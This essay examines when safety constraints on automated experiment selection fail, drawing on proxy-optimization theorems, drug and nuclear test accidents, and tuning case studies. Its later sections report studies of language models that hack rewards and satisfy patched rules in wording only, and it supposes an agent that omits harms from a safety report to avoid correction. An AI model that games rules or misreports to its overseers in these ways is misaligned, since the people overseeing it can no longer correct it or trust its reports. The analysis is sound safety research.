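The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" covers any proxy that rises with every attribute it includes. If the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the proxy includes revenue but not diversity, and diversity settled above its minimum. The robot could lower diversity slightly and use the attention this freed to raise revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

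This doesn't show that the final state is bad. If all four attributes started at 1, utility would rise from 4 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being would still end at zero.

Under the second theorem, the result must be bad if, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than u. This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every missing attribute, optimization eventually brings utility down to u or below if the floor of that attribute is low enough.

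Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a smaller example of how the floor matters. Utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, but the proxy is x alone. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With the floor of y at zero, the robot ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the floor were −10, the robot would end at x = 4.32 and y = −10, with a utility of −5.68. It would have given up ten units of y to gain 0.07 of x. Lowering the floor further would keep making the outcome worse, without limit.

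The condition can fail. If the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y, each unit of x that the robot gives up frees resources for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the robot does no harm however far it goes. Harm requires trades that eventually stop being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three conditions are together sufficient: the benefit of each attribute per unit of resource use shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and resource use never rises too slowly.

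A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, thought it unjustified to assume that more of every attribute is always better. The assumption is reasonable for emissions, since cleaner air is rarely worse.

### From incomplete objectives to incomplete constraints

Both theorems are about incomplete objectives. The limit C in the model describes what is physically possible, whereas a safety constraint is a limit the designer imposes. Applying the theorems to experiment choice therefore takes another step.

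We can treat information, low pressure and clean air as three attributes, of which the selection rule's objective includes only information. Without a constraint, the reactor's pressure could reach 20. Capping it at 10 raises the guaranteed minimum of the low-pressure attribute but leaves the minimum for clean air unchanged. The first theorem would then imply that the system ends with the pressure exactly at its limit and the air as dirty as the reactor can make it. If this inference were valid in general, it would explain why searches end at the limit and would establish the third premise.

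The step fails when the system can't trade one attribute for another. The proof assumes that whenever a missing attribute is above its floor, the robot can lower it and gain something that the proxy rewards. This assumption is false in the reactor where information grows as 2a + b. At a = 10 and b = 0, the air is as clean as possible. Making it dirtier requires raising b, which at the pressure limit means lowering a by the same amount and losing information. The theorem would predict an emission of 100, but the emission is zero.

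The robot in the model can reach any combination of attributes that resources allow. A program with two controls can reach only the combinations those controls produce, and it may have no way to gain information by giving up clean air. When information grows as a + 2b, the program does have a way, and the prediction is correct.

An agent that can order equipment, hire contractors or spend money has many more ways to trade, so it is closer to the robot in the model. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about a program that adjusts two valves and better evidence about an agent with broad powers.

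The second theorem also needs a low enough floor. The exhaust can release at most 100 units of steam, and if that amount is harmless, the theorem doesn't change that. Finding the floor is the same task as working out φ, and it is just as hard for effects that come through people who read the results.

Another difference is that the theorems describe where optimization ends, not how long it takes. A laboratory that plans only 20 experiments could still reach that endpoint, because a selection rule doesn't have to approach the best setting gradually. Once a = 0 and b = 10 is in the safe set, the rule can choose it for the next run.

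Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the robot keeps every missing attribute at its starting value. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. If the reactor started at a = 1 and b = 1, the system would have to leave b at 1 and could raise a to 9. The emission would stay at 1, and a system whose information grows as a + 2b would get 11 units instead of 20. But the designer would have to know that b affects the emission or hold every suspect control still, and she can't learn what a control does if it never moves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

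### Neth's objections

Neth, a philosopher, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm.

One objection is that compactness is too weak, because it doesn't establish that utility falls in any particular case. In the example with x and y, a robot that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 lowers utility from 6 to 4.25, while one that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 raises it from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second the floor stops the robot before it does any overall harm.

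Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. In the same example, he rescales utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The robot still goes to the same corner and misses the best state, so the outcome is no better, but compactness now fails and the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every best possible state, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. Since optimizing the proxy drives all the missing attributes to their floors, it can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some missing attribute is above its floor now, and that any possible state with this attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than at the start.

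Actual Balance is easier to apply to a laboratory because it depends on facts about the place. The designer can ask whether the neighbourhood would be worse off with the exhaust at its maximum, however much the experiment taught. The answer is probably no if the exhaust is steam, but may well be yes if it is a poison that kills the fish in the river. But she can ask this only about effects she can name. Neth's argument also relies on the first theorem, so it too does not hold when the controls offer no way to trade the missing attribute for information. Neth recognizes that a lack of control might prevent this kind of failure but thinks it unwise to count on that.

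Neth is also doubtful about remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by changing the proxy over time, but Neth points out that the best version of their method requires the person to measure how much each attribute matters in each state. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest approach is to stop as soon as things get worse, but someone has to notice, and Neth warns that the effects may be delayed. In the reactor, someone would have to monitor the exhaust to notice a rise in the emission.

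### When the objective is almost right

Leaving out an attribute is only one way to get an objective wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a disaster would still be possible if researchers could guarantee before deployment that an agent's values were close to human values. It defines an agent's values as catastrophic if human value always falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's power to optimize grows without limit.

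In a world with finitely many states, the researchers' test limits the share of states that the agent values differently than people do. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider some states better than others and none perfect, catastrophic values can pass a test that allows even one error. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible states. People value three of the states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash.

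If people consider some states perfect, an agent that chooses the worst state must be wrong about all the perfect ones and at least one more, provided that people use at least three different values. The reactor has 66 allowed settings if a and b are whole numbers. If none is perfect, one error is enough, so an agent could be right about 98 percent of the settings and still choose the worst. If 10 were perfect, it would take 11 errors.

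Suppose an agent passes a test if its values differ from human values by more than α in less than a share β of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, catastrophic values can pass this test for any α and β above zero, however small. The proof gives the agent nearly correct values almost everywhere, but adds a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent values that state most.

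A limit on slopes would rule out such a spike. Suppose the world is a line from 0 to 1 and neither human values nor the agent's can change by more than 5 per unit of distance. If the two differ by the maximum of 1 at the worst state, they must differ by more than 0.1 everywhere within a distance of 0.09, which covers at least 9 percent of the line. A test that samples the whole line evenly and allows such disagreement in only 5 percent of cases would exclude those values. LoSBO uses the same kind of assumption to certify settings, and in both cases it helps only with quantities the designer has listed.

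Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about every attribute people care about but weighs them differently. The relevant states are those on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the possible states are bounded, such an agent can lower human value to a given level, whatever optimization method it uses, if and only if some state on the frontier is that bad. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet its best plan may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

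King's proposal to include environmental risk in the score therefore reduces the emission only if the designer gives that risk enough weight. Suppose information grows as a + 2b and the designer subtracts λb² for the emission. With λ at 0.1, the best choice is b = 5, which emits 25 units. With λ at 0.05 or below, the best choice is b = 10, the same as if she had left the emission out. A constraint that capped the emission at 25 would hold whatever λ she chose.

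Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic values can exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce them, and they describe the values they construct for the continuous world as "not particularly natural". Under a strict test, they expect the most natural values to be well aligned. Their results also concern agents that pursue a mistaken version of human values, while a selection rule favors informative experiments and may not represent human values at all. In experiment choice, too, a safety model can be accurate for nearly every setting and still fail if one of the few exceptions is the setting with the highest score.

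### A drug trial 500 times below the safe dose

Some experiments, including a drug trial in 2006 and a nuclear test in 1954, were run within limits that turned out to rest on incomplete models. These two show how large an unforeseen effect can be. Neither involved an optimizer, so they can't show that a search for information finds harmful settings. They are also famous because they went wrong, so they don't indicate how often such limits fail.

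The drug was TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activates immune cells called T cells by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's development, reports that tests in monkeys found 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, given for four consecutive weeks, to be safe. The investigators treated this as the highest dose with no observed adverse effect. *Beyond Body Weight* reports that the first human dose was 500 times lower, which makes it 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

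On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412 at about the same time. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six developed a life-threatening cytokine storm, a massive release of the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. All six had multiple organ failure, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

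The main explanation is that certain human T cells, called effector memory cells, carry a lot of CD28, while *Immune‐related adverse events of antibody‐based biological medicines in cancer therapy* notes that the same cells in the test monkeys do not. The monkeys therefore couldn't show the reaction at any dose, and dividing their safe dose by 500 gave a number that had little to do with the reaction in humans. *Living in LALA land* adds that the reaction also required another part of the antibody to bind to other receptors, whose role people seem to have underestimated. Researchers took six years to work out the science.

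In the terms used for the reactor, the dose was the constrained quantity, and it stayed well within its limit. The estimate of φ, the link from dose to harm, was wrong because the investigators had made it using animals that lacked the relevant cells. This supports the claim that an omitted effect can be large while every measured quantity looks safe. It doesn't support the claim that such effects become large at the limit, since the volunteers received a five-hundredth of the dose that the monkeys had tolerated. A larger margin might have helped, but nobody could have calculated the right one from the monkey data.

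By contrast, the investigators could easily have limited the number of people exposed without understanding the reaction. If they had given the drug to one volunteer and waited a day, the other five would probably have escaped harm. After the trial, the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance to include designs in which one participant receives the drug first. It also required tests on human tissue for high-risk drugs, and starting doses based on the smallest amount expected to have any biological effect.

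Waiting a day works only when the harm appears quickly. *Beyond Body Weight* also describes a 1993 trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug that caused liver failure, killing five people and leaving two others in need of transplants. The drug had shown no sign of this problem in several animal species. It damaged the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, because a transporter that only humans have let it reach the mitochondrial DNA.

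### A nuclear test with an unexpected reaction

On 1 March 1954, the United States carried out the Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the US Department of Energy's catalogue of American nuclear tests lists the actual yield as 15 megatons.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, which takes part in fusion, and the more plentiful lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fueled more fusion, and the neutrons from that fusion caused more fission in the bomb's uranium.

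Fallout landed on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the area the United States had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died later that year. Both the larger yield and the wind, which carried the fallout towards inhabited islands, contributed to the exposure.

The designers of Castle Bravo predicted its yield, but they left a reaction out of the calculation. The case is therefore closer to a model that underestimates a reactor's pressure than to the invented reactor, whose emission was not modeled at all. It is still relevant to omitted effects because an error inside the experiment affected people far outside it. Any precaution based on the predicted yield was inadequate, and even a safety margin of 50 percent would have allowed for only 9 megatons.

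## Whether adding more constraints solves the problem

The argument's fourth premise is that capping each newly discovered effect doesn't solve the problem, because the next choice may have an effect that nobody has listed.

### A second limit on the reactor

When information grew as a + 2b, the selection rule gave a = 0 and b = 10 under the pressure limit of 10, and the reactor emitted 100 units. The reactor's owner now adds the limit b² ≤ 25, so b can't go above 5. The best setting within both limits is a = 5 and b = 5. It yields 15 units of information instead of 20, and the reactor emits 25 units.

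But the reactor also leaves a × b units of residue in its drain, which nobody has considered. At the old setting, a was zero, so there was no residue. The new cap has cut one effect to a quarter but raised the residue to 25 units, the most possible under the pressure limit.

The owner may still be better off. If a unit of residue does as much harm as a unit of exhaust, the total harm falls from 100 to 50. The cap makes things worse only if a unit of residue is more than three times as harmful as a unit of exhaust. She couldn't have foreseen the residue from her records, because a sensor in the drain would have read zero in every run at the old setting.

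She can add a third limit, such as a × b ≤ 9. The rule then gives a = 1.8 and b = 5, which yields 11.8 units of information and keeps all three quantities within their limits. If there are no other effects, she needs no more limits, but the added limits have reduced the information by 41 percent.

The example proves only that a new constraint can make another effect worse. Its numbers favour the premise, since a × b peaks at exactly the choice that the second limit leads to. If the residue had been proportional to b, the cap on the exhaust would have reduced it too.

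### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes the general pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If the designer penalizes the option a search settles on, the next-best option may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drugs, it plans to pay people to do so, and later to run an advertising campaign. After the last patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to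 produce opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit.

The story is a thought experiment that depends on the AI continually gaining new options. Yudkowsky also points out that when a law closes off a profitable scheme, people very often move to a similar one that barely stays within the letter of the law. He concedes that people are poor analogies for algorithms.

He expects the pattern under three conditions:

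1. The system's search can find substitutes, so that blocking one option leads it to another that serves the same purpose.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant substitutes.
3. The designer has no complete specification of what she values.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a program must avoid the centre square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check, but it fails the third condition because the rules define a win exactly, so a programmer can tell the program which final positions are good without an endless series of patches.

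### Two valves and a ten-step procedure

A program that adjusts two valves meets the first condition. It ranks the allowed settings by how informative they are, so if the owner forbids the top one, it uses the next.

It does not clearly meet the second, because the owner can list the settings more easily than their consequences. Of the 66 whole-number settings within the pressure limit, the cap on the exhaust leaves 51. She could run each of them once under supervision and judge the results without a general definition of harm. But her inspection would miss a residue that takes a year to poison the soil.

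If the agent can instead devise new procedures, there may be too many to inspect even after a constraint is added. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and each step can be any of 20 laboratory operations. That allows about 10 trillion procedures, and forbidding one operation still leaves about 6 trillion. If the agent can also invent a new operation, the designer doesn't even know all the operations a procedure might include.

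The third condition holds here too. Yudkowsky's example is "poisonous", a single word to a person but a very complicated region in the space of possible molecules. A designer who forbids the poisons she can name rules out only a small part of that region.

In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted it would matter much. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes something and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks doomed. Yudkowsky suspected advanced agents would end up maximizing something over a rich space anyway. Constrained experiment selection comes close to the design Christiano dismissed, since it maximizes information subject to a list of limits. That design is sensible for controlling two valves, but Christiano's comment is a reason to choose a different one for an agent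 that writes its own procedures.

### Patching a simulated rulebook a hundred times

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on repeated patching. It used 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes legislators or regulators had later closed. A language model proposed strategies, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. The first model was rewarded in training for high scores but was not asked to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited one, the system wrote a new rule against it into the first model's instructions.

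Most runs lasted ten rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five to 100. The model kept finding loopholes throughout the longer runs, with totals ranging from 12 in one rule system to 65 in another. The highest scores came within the first dozen or so rounds in three of the systems and around rounds 36 and 50 in the other two. So the patches seem to have made loopholes less rewarding without eliminating them. Many of the later strategies used the same mechanism in language that looked more compliant, because the new rules had targeted the visible result rather than the mechanism.

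The strength of the search also mattered. In the systems based on real regulations, the model found loopholes matching 61 percent of the historical amendments when trained, and 43 percent when it saw the accumulating rules but received no training. Penalties 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many historical ones the model eventually found.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence for a mechanism, and they caution that they did not test defences such as formal verification or human review. Their patches were sentences, which a language model can satisfy in wording only. The evidence therefore applies much better to an agent that works under a written safety manual than to one limited by a sensor-enforced cap on exhaust, which the agent cannot reinterpret.

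### When the patching ends

Adding a cap after each bad effect works when there are few effects, the owner can detect all of them, and none is irreversible. If there are N possible effects, she notices each one the first time it is excessive, and every cap she adds holds, she will have at most N bad experiments. Three bad experiments may be acceptable in exchange for a working reactor. If she needs 50 runs to notice each effect, the maximum rises to 50N. If one of the effects is an explosion or a death, even one bad experiment of that kind is too many.

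Computer experiments often meet these conditions. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) presents a method for problems in which nobody knows beforehand which settings satisfy the constraints. One of its examples is tuning a neural network that must fit within a memory limit. A network that is too large wastes some computing time, and the algorithm learns to avoid similar ones. But the designer already knows that memory matters and only needs to learn which settings exceed the limit, so the method doesn't help her discover an effect she never thought of.

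A single well-chosen constraint can sometimes replace a series of patches. If the owner had lowered the pressure limit to 5 at the start, the rule would have given a = 0 and b = 5. That experiment yields 10 units of information, emits 25 units and leaves no residue.

| Limits | Chosen setting | Information | Exhaust | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure 10 | a = 0, b = 10 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Pressure 10, exhaust 25 | a = 5, b = 5 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
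| Pressure 10, exhaust 25, residue 9 | a = 1.8, b = 5 | 11.8 | 25 | 9 |
| Pressure 5 | a = 0, b = 5 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

With the pressure at 5 or below, the residue can't exceed 6.25 units at any setting. The owner gets 1.8 fewer units of information than she would with three separate limits, but this limit bounds the residue even before she knows the residue exists. This works because the pressure and the residue, unlike venting through the bypass valve, depend on the same two controls.

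The article *patch resistant* describes a similar escape from patching in the history of AI. Early programs struggled to reason that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers using formal logic kept adding special cases, until causal models captured the whole pattern compactly. Calling a problem patch-resistant is therefore a warning against simple fixes, but the problem may still have a solution. The article offers less hope for human values, because it takes them to have no such compact core. It also warns that a system people have patched until it works may fail badly once it becomes more capable. A laboratory's list of limits therefore needs another review when the software gains a new control, even if the list has worked for years.

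### The safe set as an allow-list

The AI in the happiness story may do anything its programmers haven't forbidden, whereas SafeOpt may run only the settings it has certified. Its safe set is an allow-list, which Yudkowsky recommends over an expanding space of options with some categories removed. His article therefore supports safe Bayesian optimization more than the fourth premise suggests.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains how such a list could extend beyond the approved examples. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and includes far fewer numbers. An AI that prefers the narrow rule stays close to what people have approved, so people don't have to think of every way an unfamiliar case could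 go wrong.

The reply is that a safe set lists settings, but their effects are what matter outside the laboratory. SafeOpt certified the setting a = 0 and b = 10 because its pressure was acceptable, but nobody had approved the emission at that setting. SafeOpt is therefore an allow-list only for the quantities in its constraints, and it permits any value of the others that comes with an approved pressure.

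*Conservative concept boundary* anticipates part of this problem. A poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one in a photograph, so Yudkowsky wants to draw the boundary around the causes of the sensor readings rather than the readings themselves. The reactor's pressure gauge has the same limitation as the photograph, since different conditions in the reactor can produce the same reading.

The owner can make the safe set more conservative by limiting how far the program may move. Suppose it may change a and b by a combined total of at most one unit from a setting where someone has inspected the surroundings. The first step from a = 1 and b = 1 can raise the emission from 1 unit to 4 at most, and the next can raise it to 9. Reaching b = 10 would take at least nine steps, with an inspection after each one. Somebody would probably notice a smell or a stain long before the emission reached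 100, even if nobody had listed emissions as something to check.

Limiting how far each experiment departs from earlier ones protects against effects that grow gradually and appear quickly. The measure of distance must also include every relevant difference. In the TGN1412 drug trial, the dose was small, but the step from monkeys to humans was very large.

A powerful search can also cause trouble while staying within the approved set. Yudkowsky warns that even a simple, conservative category may contain some dangerous cases, and that strong optimization may find them. For example, an allow-list of 20 familiar operations still permits about 10 trillion different ten-step procedures. He suggests that the AI flag unusual steps and ask a person before taking them.

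### Listing effects instead of settings

An allow-list of effects would answer the objection more directly. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else". His agent divides the world into objects and assigns probabilities to what each object is. It receives a penalty when its actions change those probabilities, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards, unless the change is on the list. People compile the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes.

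Turner tested an agent with a list of acceptable changes in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, where it had to reach a goal quickly and only the list penalized breaking objects. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the list reached every goal and broke none. If someone leaves an acceptable change off the list, the agent misses an opportunity, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can allow harm.

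The method still depends on what the agent can recognize. It needs a vocabulary of objects that covers most harms at least indirectly, so an invisible gas could go unpenalized unless it leads to some change the agent can observe. The agent may also mistake very slow changes for sensor noise. TurnTrout also points out that the method can't represent the importance of information, so it would not penalize an agent for erasing a hard drive with a magnet. Presumably, it would not penalize a laboratory's published results for the same reason.

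An agent that dislikes unlisted changes may also interfere too much by preventing other people from making them, a problem Turner calls clinginess. He thought the method was useful for systems of modest ability but doubted that it would keep working as they became more capable.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, by Stuart Armstrong, suggests that software might be able to work out the purpose of a list of prohibitions. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and she adds a rule each time. Under Armstrong's proposal, the robot would treat these rules as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all.

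He hoped this could extend much further, so that an AI given rules against vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. But he left open whether people could supply enough examples, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate people instead. Much later he commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

Comments below the post discuss when the inference should work. A reader pointed out that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about particular colours. The reply was that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If a person presses a button to give a reward, the simplest explanation of the reward is the button, which could lead an AI to pursue the button itself.

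The reactor's caps on b² and a × b are ambiguous in the same way. They fit the rule "don't pollute the surroundings", but they also fit "keep b low", which is simpler for a program that has data only on a and b. Only the first rule would stop the program from opening a bypass valve later.

In recent tests on language models, detectors trained on one kind of reward hacking recognized some other kinds better than others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined three ways in which models win undeserved rewards: flattering the user, padding answers and gaming coding tasks. It scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Detectors trained on flattery and tested on padding, or the reverse, scored between 0.75 and 0.77. Detectors trained on either of these and tested on coding, or the reverse, scored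 only 0.55 to 0.62.

The misbehaviour itself spread more readily. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of flattery from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing had rewarded it for flattery. This is evidence that software can generalize from one prohibition to a similar one, but it is discouraging for Armstrong's larger hope that software could generalize from cats and paintings to children.

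### Revising the objective at regular intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical argument for continual revision. Their theorems on incomplete objectives assume that the objective never changes. In a second version of the model, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then stop the robot, leave its objective alone or replace it.

Checks alone are not enough. The robot might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain before the first check, so the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute missing from its objective only to improve one that the objective includes.

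The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much the human's utility rises for each unit of resources spent on it. In the recommendation system example, sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ), where sᵢ is the attribute's level, so the attribute with the lowest level has the highest sensitivity. Suppose revenue is 1, engagement and diversity are 5 each, and well-being is 7. The squares add up to 100, the limit, and utility is 18. If the objective is revenue alone, raising it from 1 to 2 takes 3 units of users' attention. Even if the robot takes all 3 from engagement, which falls to 4.69, utility still rises by 0.69.

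Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an efficient robot with such an objective always does some good near its starting point. If the person keeps updating the objective and the robot moves slowly enough between checks, utility keeps rising until more attributes are tied for the highest sensitivity than the objective can include.

If the robot can also hold every missing attribute constant, the process leads to the best possible state. In each round, the person gives it the most and least sensitive attributes. In the example these are revenue and well-being, and the robot brings both to 5. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 after one round, compared with 14.1 under the fixed objective.

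These results are about objectives, so they don't prove that revising constraints works, but they indicate what revision needs. One requirement is that the robot act slowly enough for its owner to react. SafeOpt's jump from b = 1 to b = 10 gave her no chance to do so, while steps of one unit would have given her several.

The person must also see every attribute, including the ones she left out, and know how much each matters. Neth objects, with some justification, that such a person would hardly need a proxy. But people can often recognize a harm they couldn't have listed in advance. The owner may never have thought to write a constraint about fish, but she will know something is wrong when dead fish float past the laboratory.

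Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the robot not hinder the person's attempts to change its objective. A program that only controls two valves can't hinder those attempts, but an agent that also writes the laboratory's weekly safety report could do so by leaving out the fish, so that the person doesn't know the objective needs changing.

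## Where experiments are narrow and well modeled

Many systems that people have run under safety constraints are about as limited as a program that controls only two valves, which has no means of falsifying a safety report. They adjust a drone's flight controller, the magnets of a particle accelerator or the current in an electrode. Defenders of constrained selection argue that constraints work for these systems for reasons a designer can check in advance.

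### Five conditions

Suppose a system chooses its settings from a fixed, finite menu M, and the effect w of an experiment on some outside quantity depends only on those settings. The size of that effect can never exceed

W = max over x in M of |w(x)|

However hard the system searches for information, its effect can't be worse than W, the worst effect of any experiment on the menu. For the reactor's exhaust, W is 100 units even if the designer sets no constraints. Effects nobody has thought of also have a worst case on the menu. But W could still be disastrous, so the designer needs a way to find out how large it is or to survive her mistakes. Five conditions together come close to giving her this.

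| Condition | What it contributes | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed menu of settings | Every physical effect has a maximum, and forbidding one setting creates no new ones | That omitted effects can be large, and that patching never ends |
| Known and measured routes to outside effects | The designer can work out φ and finish her list | That a constraint limits only what is written into it, and that patching never ends |
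| Stable conditions | A setting that was harmless last month is still harmless | That patching never ends |
| Reversible errors | The first appearance of an omitted effect teaches something at a bearable cost | That omitted effects can be large enough to matter |
| A selector that can't alter the menu | The other conditions stay true even when a longer menu would be more informative | That patching never ends |

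These conditions leave intact the premise that the search for information tends to push choices to the limit. The defence can accept that premise because going to the limit does no harm if the worst effect there is tolerable.

The formula leaves out what people do after reading the results. Narrow domains limit this influence, but constraints have little to do with it. Tuning a machine produces knowledge about that machine, and strangers can't do much with the two settings that make one drone fly best. The chemist's catalyst was different because her result held everywhere. Most of the evidence for constrained selection comes from tuning, so it is much stronger evidence about physical effects than about the influence of discoveries.

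### A drone that crashed once

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a small commercial drone while overhead cameras tracked its position. In each experiment, the program chose two numbers for the flight controller, and the drone then had five seconds to move one metre. The program could choose from settings that included some certain to cause a crash. The only constraint was that a controller must not perform much worse than the initial one, and the 30 experiments with a simple linear controller never violated it.

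The first constraint was not enough for a nonlinear controller. The settings that tracked the target most aggressively also amplified measurement noise, and the drone crashed even though the constraint had classed such settings as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues then limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians a second, since rapid rotation is a sign that a drone is oscillating around its target. With this limit, the program stopped exploring before it violated either constraint.

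The crash is a real example of an omitted effect, and the search for better performance led to it. But one extra constraint solved the problem in these tests. A controller with two adjustable numbers has few other ways to fail, and a laboratory can replace a small drone if it crashes.

In later experiments the drone flew in a circle, and Berkenkamp and colleagues raised its speed from 1 to 1.8 metres a second. At the higher speed, the best settings the search found only just satisfied the limit on tracking error. The flights remained safe because the constraints now covered the quantities that mattered for safety.

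### Particle accelerators

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested their method on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. One produces an intense proton beam. Particles that stray from the beam can damage the equipment, so the method had to reduce these losses by adjusting magnets within the range that operators normally use. It also had to keep 224 signals from around the machine below their limits. Where a signal had a warning level, that level was the limit, and it was lower than the level at which a separate protection system stops the beam.

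The first tests used a weak beam and five magnets. Two methods without safety constraints triggered the protection system, at steps 12 and 19, while the constrained versions did not. At full intensity, with 16 magnets, one constrained version finished two runs without interruption. Another triggered the protection system, and its run ended after 110 steps.

Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the constraint was poorly modeled. To save computing time, they had combined the 224 signals into one by taking the largest at each setting. This combined signal can change abruptly where one signal overtakes another, which makes it harder for a Gaussian process to predict. They had also left no safety margin. Nobody knows how far the signal exceeded its limit, because the protection system stopped the beam before the instruments recorded the value.

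This failure is perhaps better evidence for the defence than a clean record would have been. Kirschner and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee safety when a machine behaves in a way the algorithm didn't anticipate. The protection system does not rely on the algorithm's predictions, so it could still act when they were wrong. The mistake led to a restart, which takes time but is reversible.

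*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner and others, 2019) reports an earlier test on the institute's X-ray laser. Experts chose 5 to 40 settings for the program to adjust, and the constrained version kept the energy of the X-ray pulses above a required minimum. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the program had found a better combination of settings than the one experts had previously found with the help of a simpler optimizer.

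During those tests, however, the monitors that detect lost electrons were unavailable for technical reasons. Such losses can gradually demagnetize the magnets that produce the X-rays. The program stayed within its only limit, but that limit did not cover this known kind of damage. Even experts who know all the ways damage can occur may be unable to measure one of them during a particular test. In the 2022 tests on the same laser, 16 loss monitors supplied a constraint, and Kirschner and colleagues observed no losses.

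### Stimulating the spinal cord

Electrodes on the spinal cord can help some paralysed patients move, but a badly chosen current can be painful or set back their rehabilitation. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes 564 trials over ten weeks with one patient, paralysed in all four limbs, who was practising gripping. The electrodes stayed fixed, and the program adjusted only the frequency and strength of the stimulation. It tried no unsafe settings, and after about 400 trials it had found some that clearly worked better than the physicians' best choice.

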